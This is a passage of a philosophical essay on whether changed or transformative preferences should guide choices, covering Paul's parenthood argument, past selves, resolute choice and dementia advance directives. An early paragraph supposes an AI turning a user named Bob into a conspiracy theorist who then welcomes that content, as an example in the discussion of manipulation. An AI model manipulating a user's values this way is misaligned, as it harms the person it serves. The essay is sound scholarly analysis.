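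They also prove that a fixed function is always available once somebody has made the choice. The modeller stores the whole history in the state and gives a single reward at the end, equal to the score the chosen rule assigns to that history. This works whether the rule follows Ana's present preferences or her future ones. So being able to describe a decision with a fixed function is no evidence that the person's values are fixed.

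The numbers may not contain enough information to make the choice. In one of their examples, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist who then welcomes conspiracy content. In another, an AI can nudge a tired woman called Diana into exercising, after which she welcomes the nudges. The two examples have the same mathematical structure and rewards, but many people would object to the first AI and approve of the second.

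### Evidence for discovery or change

It would still be useful to know which changes are discoveries, because a person has a good reason to defer to a later self who differs only in knowing more. We can ask whether the earlier self would agree once informed. We used this test to distinguish the learner driver's case from Blandine's, and it works well when someone can give the earlier self the information.

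The test fails for transformative experiences. If Ana can learn what having a child is like only by having one, nobody can inform her earlier self without giving her the experience, which may also change her values. We would need someone with a mother's knowledge and Ana's earlier values, and there may never be such a person. Carroll and colleagues are sceptical that we could work out what such a person would say. They point out that nobody can put a person into the perfectly informed, calm and impartial state of mind that such theories describe, and that an observer can't in general recover both a person's biases and her underlying preferences from her behaviour.

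Other evidence is less direct. Knowledge usually lasts, so if someone's new preference disappears when she recovers from an illness or stops taking a drug, it probably came from the illness or drug rather than from something she learned. Heroin acts on the brain, so if preferences are brain states, years of heavy use would probably change some of them. Stigler and Becker's model fits an addict's growing use without any change in taste, but that fit doesn't show that his tastes stayed the same.

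Disagreement between well-informed people also suggests that some differences in values don't come from ignorance. Broome doubts that either he or the financial adviser is irrational or lacks information. If two people can know the facts and still rank those lives differently, one person could presumably switch from the first ranking to the second without learning anything new.

People's reports about their own past are weaker evidence. A mother who says she had always wanted this but hadn't known it may be right, but a mother whose values had changed might well say the same, because she would be looking back with her new values.

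## Can people value an experience unlike any they have had?

In her table, Ana gave life as a mother a 9 before she became one. L. A. Paul thinks that no childless person can rationally give that life a rating, whether high or low. Many people decide whether to have a child by asking what it would be like, comparing that with staying childless, and choosing the life they expect to find better. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that this way of deciding isn't rational, whichever option they pick.

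### Paul's argument

Paul draws on two older ideas, one of which is a thought experiment that the philosopher Frank Jackson described in 1986. Mary, a brilliant scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every scientific fact about colour. When she walks out and sees something red, she still learns what it is like to see red. Jackson used the case to argue that some facts are not physical. Paul takes no side on that and uses only the point that Mary could not have known beforehand what seeing red would be like, and so could not have known whether it would delight or frighten her, or how strongly.

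The other idea comes from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's 2006 work on "big decisions". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these are decisions, such as whether to marry, that change a person's core beliefs and desires and may be irreversible. Ullmann-Margalit thought that the usual standards of rational choice don't apply to them, because the person who emerges is in some sense a different person. She suggested that people can still act reasonably by making the change more gradual and keeping a way out for longer. Couples do this when they live together before marrying, but they can't try out parenthood in the same way.

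Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out Paul's argument in steps. For the choice to have a child, it goes roughly like this:

1. Having a first child is epistemically transformative.
2. So a childless person cannot know what having a child would be like for her.
3. If she does not know what it would be like, she cannot rationally judge how good or bad the experience would be for her.
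4. If she cannot judge that, she cannot rationally choose between having a child and staying childless on the basis of what it would be like.
5. So she cannot rationally make the choice in the ordinary way.

Paul supports the first step by saying that nobody has seen and touched her own newborn before her first child arrives, and that no earlier experience is close enough to work from. The third step is the most controversial. Paul accepts that people's decisions can be rational when their utilities are only approximate, but she thinks a prospective parent can't even approximate them, so a guess could be right only by luck.

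The fourth step relies on the expected utility formula, which requires a utility for every outcome. Some decision rules, such as maximin, don't require probabilities. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use it to choose steak over seafood, because she has eaten good and bad seafood before. But maximin still requires utilities, so it can't help someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, decide whether to try it.

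Under Paul's argument, a person can still rationally have a child for reasons other than what the experience would be like, such as wanting an heir, though Paul thinks the experience itself could be good or bad enough to outweigh such reasons. The argument also depends on realism about utility. In the review *Transformative Experience*, Villiger (2024) notes that the argument is mainly a problem for people who want to use their utilities to deliberate. A constructivist requires only that Ana's rankings be consistent, which doesn't help her much if she is still trying to form a ranking.

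Paul's 2014 book opens with a stranger case, in which a person has the chance to become a vampire. The thought of drinking blood disgusts her, but the vampires she knows say that their life is wonderful and that she will be glad she joined them. She can't check this without becoming one, and she can't predict her later tastes. Respectable vampires avoid human blood, but Paul imagines a new vampire who can't stand chicken blood and craves human blood. This case adds personal transformation to epistemic transformation.

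### Averaging over an unknown utility

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew argues that a person can calculate expected utility even when the utility of an outcome is unknown. He has never eaten Vegemite, and he imagines a coin bet that wins him a slice of toast with Vegemite on heads and loses him £1 on tails. He knows how much he would mind losing the pound, but he doesn't know how much he would value the toast. So he treats his utility for the toast as another uncertain fact about the world and divides his credence among its possible values.

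With invented numbers, suppose the toast is worth 6 to him if he likes Vegemite and −2 if he doesn't, and his credence that he would like it is 0.3. Losing £1 is worth −1, and declining the bet is worth 0.

| Possibility | Credence | Utility of betting | Credence × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and he likes Vegemite | 0.15 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Heads, and he dislikes it | 0.35 | −2 | −0.7 |
| Tails | 0.50 | −1 | −0.5 |
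| Total | 1 | | −0.3 |

He should decline. If he then learned that half of people like him enjoy Vegemite, his credence and the total would both rise to 0.5, and he should accept. He can make both decisions without imagining the taste.

Pettigrew applies the same method to parenthood. In one case, a woman is sure that having a child would not change her values, so her only problem is not knowing what it would be like. She reads a survey in which 70% of people like her give being a parent a high utility and 30% a low one. If "high" means 9, "low" means 1 and she gives staying childless a 6, then having a child has an expected utility of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6, and she should have one. If she found out that the people in the survey were unlike her in every other way, she should stop relying on it. If she then gave the high and low utilities a credence of 0.5 each, the expected utility of having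 a child would be 5, and she should stay childless.

It is less clear where the 9 and the 1 come from. Other parents' utilities may not be on the woman's scale, just as Ana's different selves may not share one. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, points out that translating between two scales requires matching two points on one with two points on the other, and he doubts such points exist. Surveys can use words like "satisfied" instead, but people may mean different things by them. Small errors can also change the decision. If "high" means 8 rather than 9, the 6.6 becomes 5.9 and the woman should stay childless. So Pettigrew's method works well only when one option is far ahead of the other.

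Paul answers Pettigrew differently, objecting that a choice based on how other people turned out would not be authentic. That objection applies to most of the replies, so it helps to first see how good the evidence from other people can be.

### The mystery closet

Dougherty and colleagues argue directly against the third step. Mary, still in her room, reads about a "Mystery Closet" at a travelling funfair that gives customers an extremely rare experience. Entry is free, and thousands have tried it and all say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what the experience is like, but she has excellent evidence that it is good, so it would obviously be rational for her to go in. Similarly, most people have never been tortured, but they know they should refuse to be tortured for a couple of dollars.

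Testimony can help even when it is mixed. If half of the people who eat durian quite like the taste and the other half find it slightly nauseating, Mary can give each reaction a credence of 0.5 and decide based on how she feels about risk. She can also learn by watching, just as anyone can see that a dog running around a beach is enjoying itself, even without knowing what it is like to be a dog.

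In correspondence with Dougherty and colleagues, Paul accepted that Mary can rationally rely on testimony about the closet and the durian. She answers that many transformative experiences aren't like these, because people value them very differently. Parents disagree about parenthood much more than the customers disagree about the closet.

Dougherty and colleagues reply that this is an ordinary kind of uncertainty. Someone who goes out under a grey sky doesn't know whether she will walk home wet or dry, though she knows what each is like. Decision theory is meant to handle such uncertainty. Sparse or conflicting evidence can make it hard to settle on a credence, but this happens with familiar experiences too. Given the closet example, I would not rely much on the third step. The example shows that a person can know how good an experience would be without knowing what it would be like, so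 the question becomes how much evidence a prospective parent can get.

### Similar experiences and imagination

Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has brought up a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has at least some idea of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that Harman may have known enough already, in which case a first child would not have been transformative for her. This reply keeps Paul's definition of transformative experience intact, but it makes the argument apply to fewer people. Paul also denies that babysitting is enough, because it does not involve the hormonal changes or the bond with one's own child. Dougherty and colleagues think even partial knowledge is useful. A nursery teacher who loves caring for children and doesn't mind the mess has some reason to expect to enjoy being a parent.

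Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice. A prospective parent can find out that new parents lose sleep and money, and she may know from her student days what it is like to be tired and poor. She can build a picture of parenthood from such parts. But as Paul points out, the unknown part of the experience could matter more than everything she can predict. She also can't tell from having been a tired student how much she would mind being tired for her own baby's sake.

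The philosopher Amy Kind thinks the difficulty of imagining a new experience is a matter of degree. Imagining a first evening of babysitting is fairly easy, and a person with a good imagination might work up from there to parenthood. Nomy Arpaly adds that people often fail to imagine something because a detail hasn't occurred to them. For example, few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach.

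Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, agrees that people can train their imaginations and should try to. But she thinks there is a limit, and that someone who has only seen a film about the Vietnam War couldn't credibly tell a veteran that they know what it was like. Her case is strongest for new senses. If a man who was born blind is told that green will be his favourite colour, he learns about his future preferences but not what green looks like.

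According to Villiger's review, Mathony and Messerli's *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (2022) pooled studies of how well people predict their own feelings and found that they did no worse with transformative outcomes than with familiar ones. This counts against the idea that transformative experiences are uniquely hard to predict, but it doesn't show that people predict them well, because they also make mistakes about familiar outcomes.

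### From a percentage to a person

Sarah Moss has explained why someone may have good statistics about other people and still not know her own chances. Suppose 50% of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who is going to decline one doesn't know that she has a 50% chance of a miraculous experience, because the figure for her group is 10%. Moss also claims that a woman who can't rule out being in that group doesn't know that her chance is 50% either. With parenthood, nobody is sure which traits put a person in a group whose chances differ from the average.

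But a person can have a reasonable credence without knowledge. Suppose one woman in five declines an epidural, and the figure is 10% among those who decline and 60% among the rest, which makes it 50% overall. A woman who thinks she is equally likely to accept or decline can then set her credence at 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. This only works because she knows which trait matters and has figures for both groups. A prospective parent often has neither, so her credence will be much closer to a guess. Moss's argument is therefore a good reason for her to distrust precise numbers, but she can still use rough ones.

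### Authenticity

Paul illustrates her objection about authenticity with two characters. Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy, but she reads the research on parents' well-being and decides against having one. Anne has always thought that a child would make her miserable, but she has one because, in her version of the story, the research favours parenthood. Paul finds both decisions bizarre. Sally and Anne may be rational, but each has left her own view out of the decision. Prospective parents must therefore either follow the evidence and ignore what they think parenthood would be like for them, or follow their own projections and fail to be rational.

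In her 2014 book, Paul says that people decide authentically when they assess their preferences from a first-person point of view. According to Villiger's review, this standard is so demanding that even if a woman miraculously knew exactly how much she would value having a child, Paul would not call her choice authentic unless she had worked it out by imagining the life from the inside.

Paul's critics think that Anne has just learned something about herself. Pettigrew contrasts Anne's kind of reasoning with that of someone who obeys her social group's values and ignores her own. Someone who uses a survey to predict her own utilities is still trying to do what is best by her own values. We don't usually think people are inauthentic when they exercise because of health statistics. Dougherty and colleagues make a similar distinction. It is plausible that an authentic chooser must aim to satisfy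 her own preferences, but much less plausible that she must use only her imagination to discover them.

There is evidence that people care about something like authenticity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Oktar and Lombrozo in which participants imagined choosing between two romantic partners. One was the better match according to a method they believed to be accurate, and the other simply felt right. Participants strongly favoured the one who felt right. The study doesn't show whether people make better choices this way.

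Paul raised a more serious version of the objection in 2019. She accepted that expert advice can supply the values that people can't work out for themselves, but she asked us to imagine that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy is happy afterwards. Experts could then accurately predict that a new patient would be happy too, but this would still be a bad reason to have a lobotomy. The vampires' enthusiasm has the same weakness, since becoming a vampire may be what makes people like being vampires.

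The mystery closet has no such problem, at least if the customers come out with the same values they went in with. Mary can learn from their testimony whether she would like the experience by her own standards, whereas she can learn from the vampires only whether she would like it by a vampire's standards. So Paul's objection to using other people as evidence seems weak to me, but the criticism doesn't answer her worry about who does the judging.

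### Choosing for or against the discovery

Paul proposes that people ask whether they want to discover what a new experience is like and who they would become, instead of trying to predict how good it would feel. Ana can answer that question without knowing what parenthood is like. She can have a child because she wants to make that discovery, or stay childless because she would rather keep her present life and remain the person she is.

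One attraction of this proposal is that it explains why someone can refuse parenthood even if the experts are right that it would make her happier. Paul says such a person is choosing in line with who she is now, and is neither obtuse nor failing to recognise her true desires.

Critics have found a problem with the value of discovery. If that value depends on how the new experience feels, Ana can't know it beforehand, just as she can't know the value of parenthood. If it doesn't, it is like the value of having an heir, and Paul has to explain why the unknown experience could outweigh the value of an heir but not the value of discovery.

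The proposal also looks odd when other people are involved. A woman who had a child just to find out what it was like would be giving the child's interests no role in her decision. A man who married for the same reason would probably be reluctant to admit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Paul could treat this as a moral objection, which would apply equally to anyone who had a child purely for their own happiness. That reply seems fair but incomplete. Ana could first rule out any choice that would be bad for the child and then choose among the remaining options out of curiosity. But many people want a child because they want to care for one, and they would think that a better reason than curiosity. They can also act on it without knowing what parenthood feels like.

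A second difficulty arises when both options are transformative. Suppose a woman can have a child or join a religious order, and knows she can't do both. Each life would teach her things she can't learn otherwise, and each would change her values. Paul says a person in this position must choose to discover one kind of life over another. But a general wish to discover things does not favour either life. If she would rather discover life as a mother, it must be because of something she already believes or cares about, so her choice depends on her present values. The philosopher Agnes Callard makes the related criticism that discovery for its own sake gives no way to value one discovery more than another. Her own account is about people who try to acquire values they don't yet fully grasp.

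A first dose of heroin would teach most people something, but they have good reason to refuse it. Paul allows that they can refuse because they don't want to become the kind of person who would result. But they are then judging their future self by their present standards, and whether they should do so is in dispute.

### Advice from AI

Software might supply some of the missing evidence, and Villiger (2026) examines how far it could help. He starts with easy choices, where a person can in principle rank the options by expected utility. For these choices, AI can find more options and make better forecasts.

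Villiger then considers what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, where two options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Someone might feel this way about becoming a doctor or a philosopher, because helping people and pursuing the truth are such different goods. Chang thinks a person can settle the matter by committing to one option, which gives her a new reason to choose it. Villiger argues that a conversation with a chatbot can help her do this, as long as she recognises a reason in the text and makes it her own. If she just does what the chatbot recommends, she hasn't committed to anything. He also warns that software which learns from behaviour may mistake a commitment for a preference, because a person who commits to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, just as if she had preferred it all along.

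Villiger thinks that AI cannot enable people to make a transformative choice rationally if they couldn't already, partly because the data are poor. Besides the problem of scale, an AI can't learn which option is best by watching what people choose, because those people didn't know either.

His main argument is that any prediction from personal data about whether Ana would enjoy parenthood rests either on other people's reactions to parenthood or on Ana's reactions to other things. Some bioethicists have proposed a "personalised patient preference predictor", which would use a patient's emails and posts to predict what treatment the patient would want. A similar system could count the baby videos Ana watches. But the count predicts nothing without a generalisation, such as "people who watch more baby videos enjoy parenthood more", which comes from data about other people. The system could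 instead use a generalisation about Ana alone, for example that she tends to enjoy things she has written about warmly, but that pattern comes from experiences other than parenthood.

I think this argument would also rule out predictions that Villiger himself accepts for easy choices, such as a streaming service's recommendation of a film the viewer has never seen. Any prediction about something new has to combine how others reacted to it with how the person reacted to other things. If the prediction is accurate, its use of other people's data matters only to someone who accepts Paul's strict view of authenticity. The problems with data are more serious, but they limit how precise forecasts can be rather than making them impossible.

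*Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* (Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful. It describes a hypothetical system that would combine a simulation of a person's mind with a model of her circumstances, run through many possible lives, and present a few of them from the point of view of the future selves who live them. In support, it cites a study in which simulations built from interviews reproduced people's survey answers with 85% accuracy, about as well as people reproduce their own answers after two weeks. But the study tested attitudes people already had. To find out whether a system could predict attitudes after a transformative experience, researchers would have to make forecasts for people about to become parents and compare them with what the parents said later. They couldn't test the system against people's own predictions, because, as *Paediatric Preference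 Prediction* points out, this would be circular if people predict their own preferences badly.

Advice of this kind can also influence people before anyone knows whether it is accurate. Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* describes an experiment in which almost 200 people facing a difficult decision were split into groups, most of which talked to AI avatars of their future selves. One group met three avatars, including one who had taken an option suggested by the AI, and people in that group said they would choose the suggested option 20% of the time. The researchers showed only positive futures, to avoid distressing people. Much like the vampires, an avatar who talks about the joys of parenthood would be reporting the judgment of the changed self, even if its report were perfectly accurate.

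Register and colleagues recognise this problem. In their example, someone knows that he would be happy in a cult, but this gives him no good reason to join if he rejects the values he would come to have. They suggest that a detailed simulation could help him judge whether those values are a legitimate development of his present ones. The simulation might give him more information, but he would still need a standard for what counts as legitimate. Villiger is right that better predictions from AI cannot by themselves settle how much weight present and future preferences should have.

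### Missing information and a changed standard

Suppose a perfect forecaster gives Ana her whole table and she believes it. She no longer needs surveys, babysitting or a good imagination, but her present ratings still differ from the ones she would have as a mother.

Pettigrew's averaging doesn't settle which row she should use, because it deals with uncertainty about her utilities, and she is no longer uncertain about them. He treats the disagreement between her selves as a separate problem, in which she has to decide how much weight to give each self. These weights are easy to confuse with credences, because she multiplies utilities by both, but she can base her credences on evidence. A good survey might raise a woman's confidence that she would be glad to be a mother from 0.5 to 0.7, but it would still leave open how much that later gladness should count against her reluctance now.

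## Do past preferences still count?

Ana's table compares her present self with selves that don't exist yet. She also has earlier selves, and anyone whose values have changed can ask whether the old ones still give them reasons to act. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought they don't. In his 1979 example, a six-year-old decides he wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. When the day comes, he no longer wants to, and it would be odd to say that his childhood plan gives him a reason to get on.

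### Roller coasters and poems

The example is awkward for the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Prudent people give things up today for what they will want in ten years, so a desire seems to count regardless of when a person has it. But Franklin-Hall (2024) points out in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that people would then also have to make sacrifices for what they used to want, and keep track of how long they had wanted it. Suppose the man wanted the ride for 43 years and has dreaded it for one. If every year counts equally, his past desire outweighs his present dread by 43 to 1.

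Brandt eventually gave up the theory over such cases. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, thinks a small repair is enough: a desire should count only if the person still has it when he gets what he wanted. In his version, a man has always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week before the party his tastes change to easy listening. Under the repaired theory, his friends should play easy listening. Old desires are still often good evidence of what someone wants now.

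Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, rejects this restriction, arguing that satisfying a desire the person no longer has does affect well-being. One difficulty is saying when the person would benefit. Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, imagines wanting in 2010 to climb Everest in 2012, developing an aversion to the idea in 2011, and then having to climb it anyway. In 2010 the climb hasn't happened yet, and in 2012 the climber hates it. Franklin-Hall would date any benefit from the moment when both the attitude and its object have existed, which settles the timing but doesn't make the forced climb seem any better for the climber.

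Perhaps the roller coaster seems irrelevant only because the boy's wish, like Erik's taste for violent rides, was conditional on its own persistence. The boy presumably assumed he would still enjoy roller coasters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit deliberately chose a case that this explanation doesn't fit. As a young man, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would go on wanting it. He later lost the desire, and he doubted that it gave him any reason to write poems. Hare's example is similar. As a small boy he wanted to be an engine-driver, and he imagines someone offering him the job just as he is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature.

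A wish that was conditional on its own persistence has no claim on a person who has lost it. But this explains only some of the cases, because an unconditional wish can seem to lose its claim too. Parfit also suggests that a past desire can be set aside if it rested on a value judgment the person has since rejected. Someone who stops thinking that poetry is the best use of her life must regard her new view as better justified, so she has no more reason to give weight to the old one than to any other belief she has discarded.

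A friend who has to choose on her behalf may share neither her earlier view nor her later one, and then needs a reason other than agreement to follow the later one. Franklin-Hall finds it inadequate to say that later selves have seen more, because people's judgment sometimes gets worse and we still go by what they now think. His own explanation is that people make up their minds over time, and a new judgment replaces the old one. A friend who weighed both would be treating her as though she had never reconsidered. This is a good argument for ignoring preferences that a person has revised, but it doesn't apply to preferences that she lost in some other way.

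### Debts to earlier selves

Pettigrew argues against the view that past values never count. A single decision in which a past self's values deserved some weight would refute that view.

One proposed exception, which Brandt credits to Parfit and James Griffin, is a deathbed conversion. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has prided himself on facing death without religious comfort. In his last hours, terrified, he wants a priest. Many people feel that he shouldn't call one, and his past values seem to be the reason. Brandt replied that Bill's new desire isn't "ideal" and that we can ignore it. But if we ignore the new desire because it is defective and the old ones because they are past, nothing is left to guide Bill's choice.

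Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed. Bill still values integrity over comfort, but fear is tempting him to act against his own values, much as someone on a diet can reach for chocolate while still caring about health. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, an atheist who spends days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and converts as a result. She has a car accident on the way home and asks for a priest as she dies. Few people would object to her request, because her values have changed. If this is right, Bill's case doesn't support giving weight to past values, and Brenda's suggests that a change made a few days ago can outweigh even a lifetime's convictions.

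A better exception involves sacrifice. Roshni's grandmother worked long hours to put Roshni's mother through school, and later gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni. Her grandmother, who has since died, would have wanted her to go to university, but Roshni is leaning slightly against it. It would be reasonable for Roshni to let her grandmother's wish tip the balance. Pettigrew thinks we can benefit the dead by bringing about what they consistently valued, just as we can benefit a living friend by giving to her favourite charity without telling her. He compares Roshni with Blandine, who got her place to study physics partly because her younger self stayed in to practise and study while her friends went out. He concludes that someone who has justly benefited from her past selves' sacrifices is obliged to give those selves' preferences some weight. How much weight is a matter for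 the theory of combining preferences.

The cases differ because the grandmother never abandoned her wish, whereas Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that if we think of a person as a series of selves, no self abandoned anything, because each earlier Blandine kept her values for as long as she existed. But this takes "self" more literally than most people would. If Blandine is one person, she seems able to release herself from an obligation to herself, as she could drop a New Year's resolution.

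His account of sacrifice causes a second problem. To stop people from creating obligations by doing unwanted favours, he says that an act done in the hope of a return is an investment and creates no debt. On this account, if Roshni's grandmother taught her so that she would go to university, Roshni owes her nothing. She owes something only if her grandmother wanted her to be free to choose. Likewise, Blandine must have been investing if she practised in order to end up in a band. If she practised to give her later self a good choice of careers, she gets what she wanted when that self chooses physics. So the principle applies most clearly when the earlier self asked for the least.

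### Binding a later self

In an example of Parfit's, a promise gives a man's earlier self some power after he changes his mind. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to cancel it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to cancel the document.

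Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. But the wife may feel that she promised the young man, and that her middle-aged husband can't speak for him. As Pettigrew summarises Parfit's view, being the same person isn't enough for the husband to release her. He must also have strong psychological connections, such as shared memories and beliefs, to the man she promised.

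It matters that the young man's cause is attractive. If he had instead despised the peasants, made his wife promise never to let him help them, and grown generous with age, most people would want her to break the promise. Even if she should keep her promise in the original case, her reason is that she gave her word, which doesn't show that giving up the land would be good for her husband now.

People without such a spouse have to deal with their later selves on their own. The economist Robert Strotz, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), studied a consumer who plans her spending over several years but ranks spending on the same dates differently as they come closer. If she doesn't notice this, she will keep making plans and dropping them, and economists now call her naive. If she does notice, they call her sophisticated, and Strotz thought she could either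 commit herself in advance or choose the best plan among those she would actually carry out. The philosopher Edward McClennen later defended resolute choice, in which a person adopts the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it because she adopted it, even when she would later prefer something else.

An invented version of the Russian's problem shows how the three differ. He has no wife to rely on and may face three choices:

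1. At 25, he can sign an irrevocable deed that gives the peasants half of the land and settles the matter, or he can stay free.
2. If he stayed free, then at 35 he can pay for the surveys and legal work that a full transfer requires, or do nothing and keep the whole estate for good.
3. If he paid, then at 45 he can give away all the land or keep it.

| Outcome | His utility at 25 | At 35 | At 45 |
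|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the deed and gives half | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Does nothing and keeps everything | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Pays, then gives everything | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Pays, then keeps everything | 1 | 3 | 8 |

At each age he uses only one column, so the columns don't need a common scale.

If he is naive, he stays free at 25 because he plans to give everything, which he rates 10. At 35 he still likes that plan best, by 7 to 5, so he pays. At 45 he prefers to keep the estate, by 8 to 3. He ends up paying the bills and keeping the estate, although at all three ages he would rather have kept it without paying.

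If he is sophisticated, he works backwards. At 45 he would keep the land. Paying at 35 would therefore lead to an outcome he then rates 3, so he would do nothing instead, which he then rates 5. This means that if he stays free at 25, he will end up keeping everything, which he now rates 2. He now rates the outcome of signing the deed 7, so he signs it.

If he is resolute, he stays free, pays, and gives everything away at 45. His young self gets the outcome he rated 10, but his older self acts against his own preference.

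Sophisticated choice doesn't require the man of 45 to respect his old ideals, since the deed leaves him nothing to decide. It explains how an earlier self can get its way without showing that it should. Resolute choice does require him to act on the old plan. This is reasonable when the change is a passing temptation and he will be glad tomorrow that he held out, but here the change is permanent. His two younger selves do better if he is resolute than if he is naive, but the man of 45 does worse, so he can't justify the plan as better for all three. The only justification left is that he used to want to carry it out, and he was trying to find out whether a past desire gives him a reason to act.

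### Margo's directive

The hardest real cases involve dementia. An advance directive is a person's instructions for her medical care in case she becomes unable to decide for herself. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, describes Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and he thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to suppose that, years earlier, Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Shelton and Geppert (2024), in *Advance directives in dementia care*, ask whether doctors should withhold antibiotics if she catches an easily treatable pneumonia.

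Dworkin thought that respecting Margo's autonomy requires counting her past preferences. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986) begins by asking why we let people make decisions that seem bad for them. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. That would make advance directives weak, because the people who write them have never lived with dementia. But that answer doesn't explain why we let people smoke when they think they shouldn't, or refuse treatment so that someone else can have it. Dworkin concludes that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. A person with severe dementia has lost the ability to do this, so we respect her autonomy by following the last decision she made while she still had that ability. He calls this precedent autonomy. It covers only actual decisions, so a family's guess about what she would have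 wanted doesn't qualify.

Dworkin supports this with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he pleads for blood while competent, doctors should give it, even if they are sure he will regret it tomorrow, because he has changed his mind. But if he pleads while temporarily deranged by an accident, they should refuse, because he can no longer reverse his own decision. Dworkin infers that incapacity justifies following the document over the plea, but predicted regret doesn't. He accepts the "austere consequences", including that doctors who save a demented patient who pleads for her life may be acting humanely but are violating her autonomy.

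The Witness will regret the transfusion in both cases, but he is competent only in the first. The comparison shows that future regret isn't enough to justify refusing him the transfusion. It doesn't show that incapacity is enough without regret, so it doesn't settle Margo's case, because she will never recover to regret her antibiotics.

Dworkin's 1993 book *Life's Dominion* adds an argument about Margo's welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, he distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoyment, from critical interests, which are interests in having what one values come about. Nobody can now satisfy a woman's childhood interest in enjoying her dolls, but it makes sense to preserve a dead sailor's beloved boat for his sake. Dworkin thought that Margo likewise still has an interest in avoiding a life she considered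 undignified.

### Dresser's reply and later views

Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, has argued against Dworkin's position for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a decision made today can affect only the patient's present and future, so it can't make up for the frustration of interests she no longer has. She also thinks that a patient's interests depend on her present capacities, and that protecting the dignity of someone who can't understand the concept makes no sense. If a person's identity over time depends on psychological continuity, the woman who signed the directive may not be the same person as the patient it would affect. Dworkin accepts that many of his conclusions would fail if dementia produced a new person, but he denies that it does.

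Dresser's practical objection, which doesn't depend on any theory of identity, is that people who write directives may not foresee how they would experience life with dementia (University of Virginia School of Law, *Dresser*). The healthy people who overestimated the misery of dialysis patients made this kind of mistake. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. *Dementia Disability and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) adds that society's duties to people with disabilities support limits on such directives.

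Agnieszka Jaworska agrees with Dworkin that an earlier self can have authority, but thinks he gives it that authority too soon. Many people with moderate Alzheimer's disease still value things such as family ties, even if they need help to act on them, and she thinks their present values should then decide. Following their present values doesn't always favour treatment. Franklin-Hall retells her example of Mr O'Connor, a devout man who had considered it completely unacceptable to withhold life-saving care. After Alzheimer's disease eroded his beliefs and his wife died, he said he was ready to die.

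Franklin-Hall objects to giving all the authority to one self at a time. In one example, Ms Bell, who has dementia, happily gives away heirlooms she had always meant to keep in the family. On Jaworska's view, her old wish doesn't count while she still cares about anything, but it counts again if she later stops caring about anything at all. It is hard to see why the importance of that wish should depend on her attitude to unrelated things.

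Franklin-Hall proposes looking at each value separately and asking whether the person can answer for having lost it. Don once wanted to be a bachelor for life and is now a contented husband and father. He can still see what attracted him to the single life, so he has revised his view and the old one no longer counts, even if he drifted into the change without thinking. A woman whose dementia has destroyed her understanding of why the heirlooms mattered hasn't revised her view, so her old wish remains part of her good. Her new pleasures count as well. When the old wish and the new pleasures conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests asking what the woman as she was before her illness would want if she were watching her present self with sympathy and knew she was about to take her place.

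Nobody can run that test, and it lets the earlier self decide. Emily Walsh argues that living with dementia may be a transformative experience, so we can't assume that a patient's new preferences come from damage rather than from what she has learned. Franklin-Hall accepts that a patient may have learned something but thinks we can often tell the difference, for instance when a devoted grandmother no longer recognises her grandchildren. Carter argues that illness, family tragedy and new circumstances disrupt everyone's plans, so we shouldn't judge whether a preference is authentic by whether it fits one coherent life story. On this view, Margo's current preference is authentic, and doctors should overrule her directive where the treatment is painless and would save her life.

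### What defeats an old preference

Franklin-Hall's question about revision separates the cases better than asking how old a preference is or how strongly the person once held it. Parfit could still understand why he had wanted to write poems, and the Russian could presumably still follow the arguments for socialism. Both changed their minds, so their old preferences have no claim on what is good for them now, though the Russian's wife may still be bound by her promise. An old preference keeps its claim when the person meant it to apply even after she stopped caring, and then lost the ability to reconsider it.

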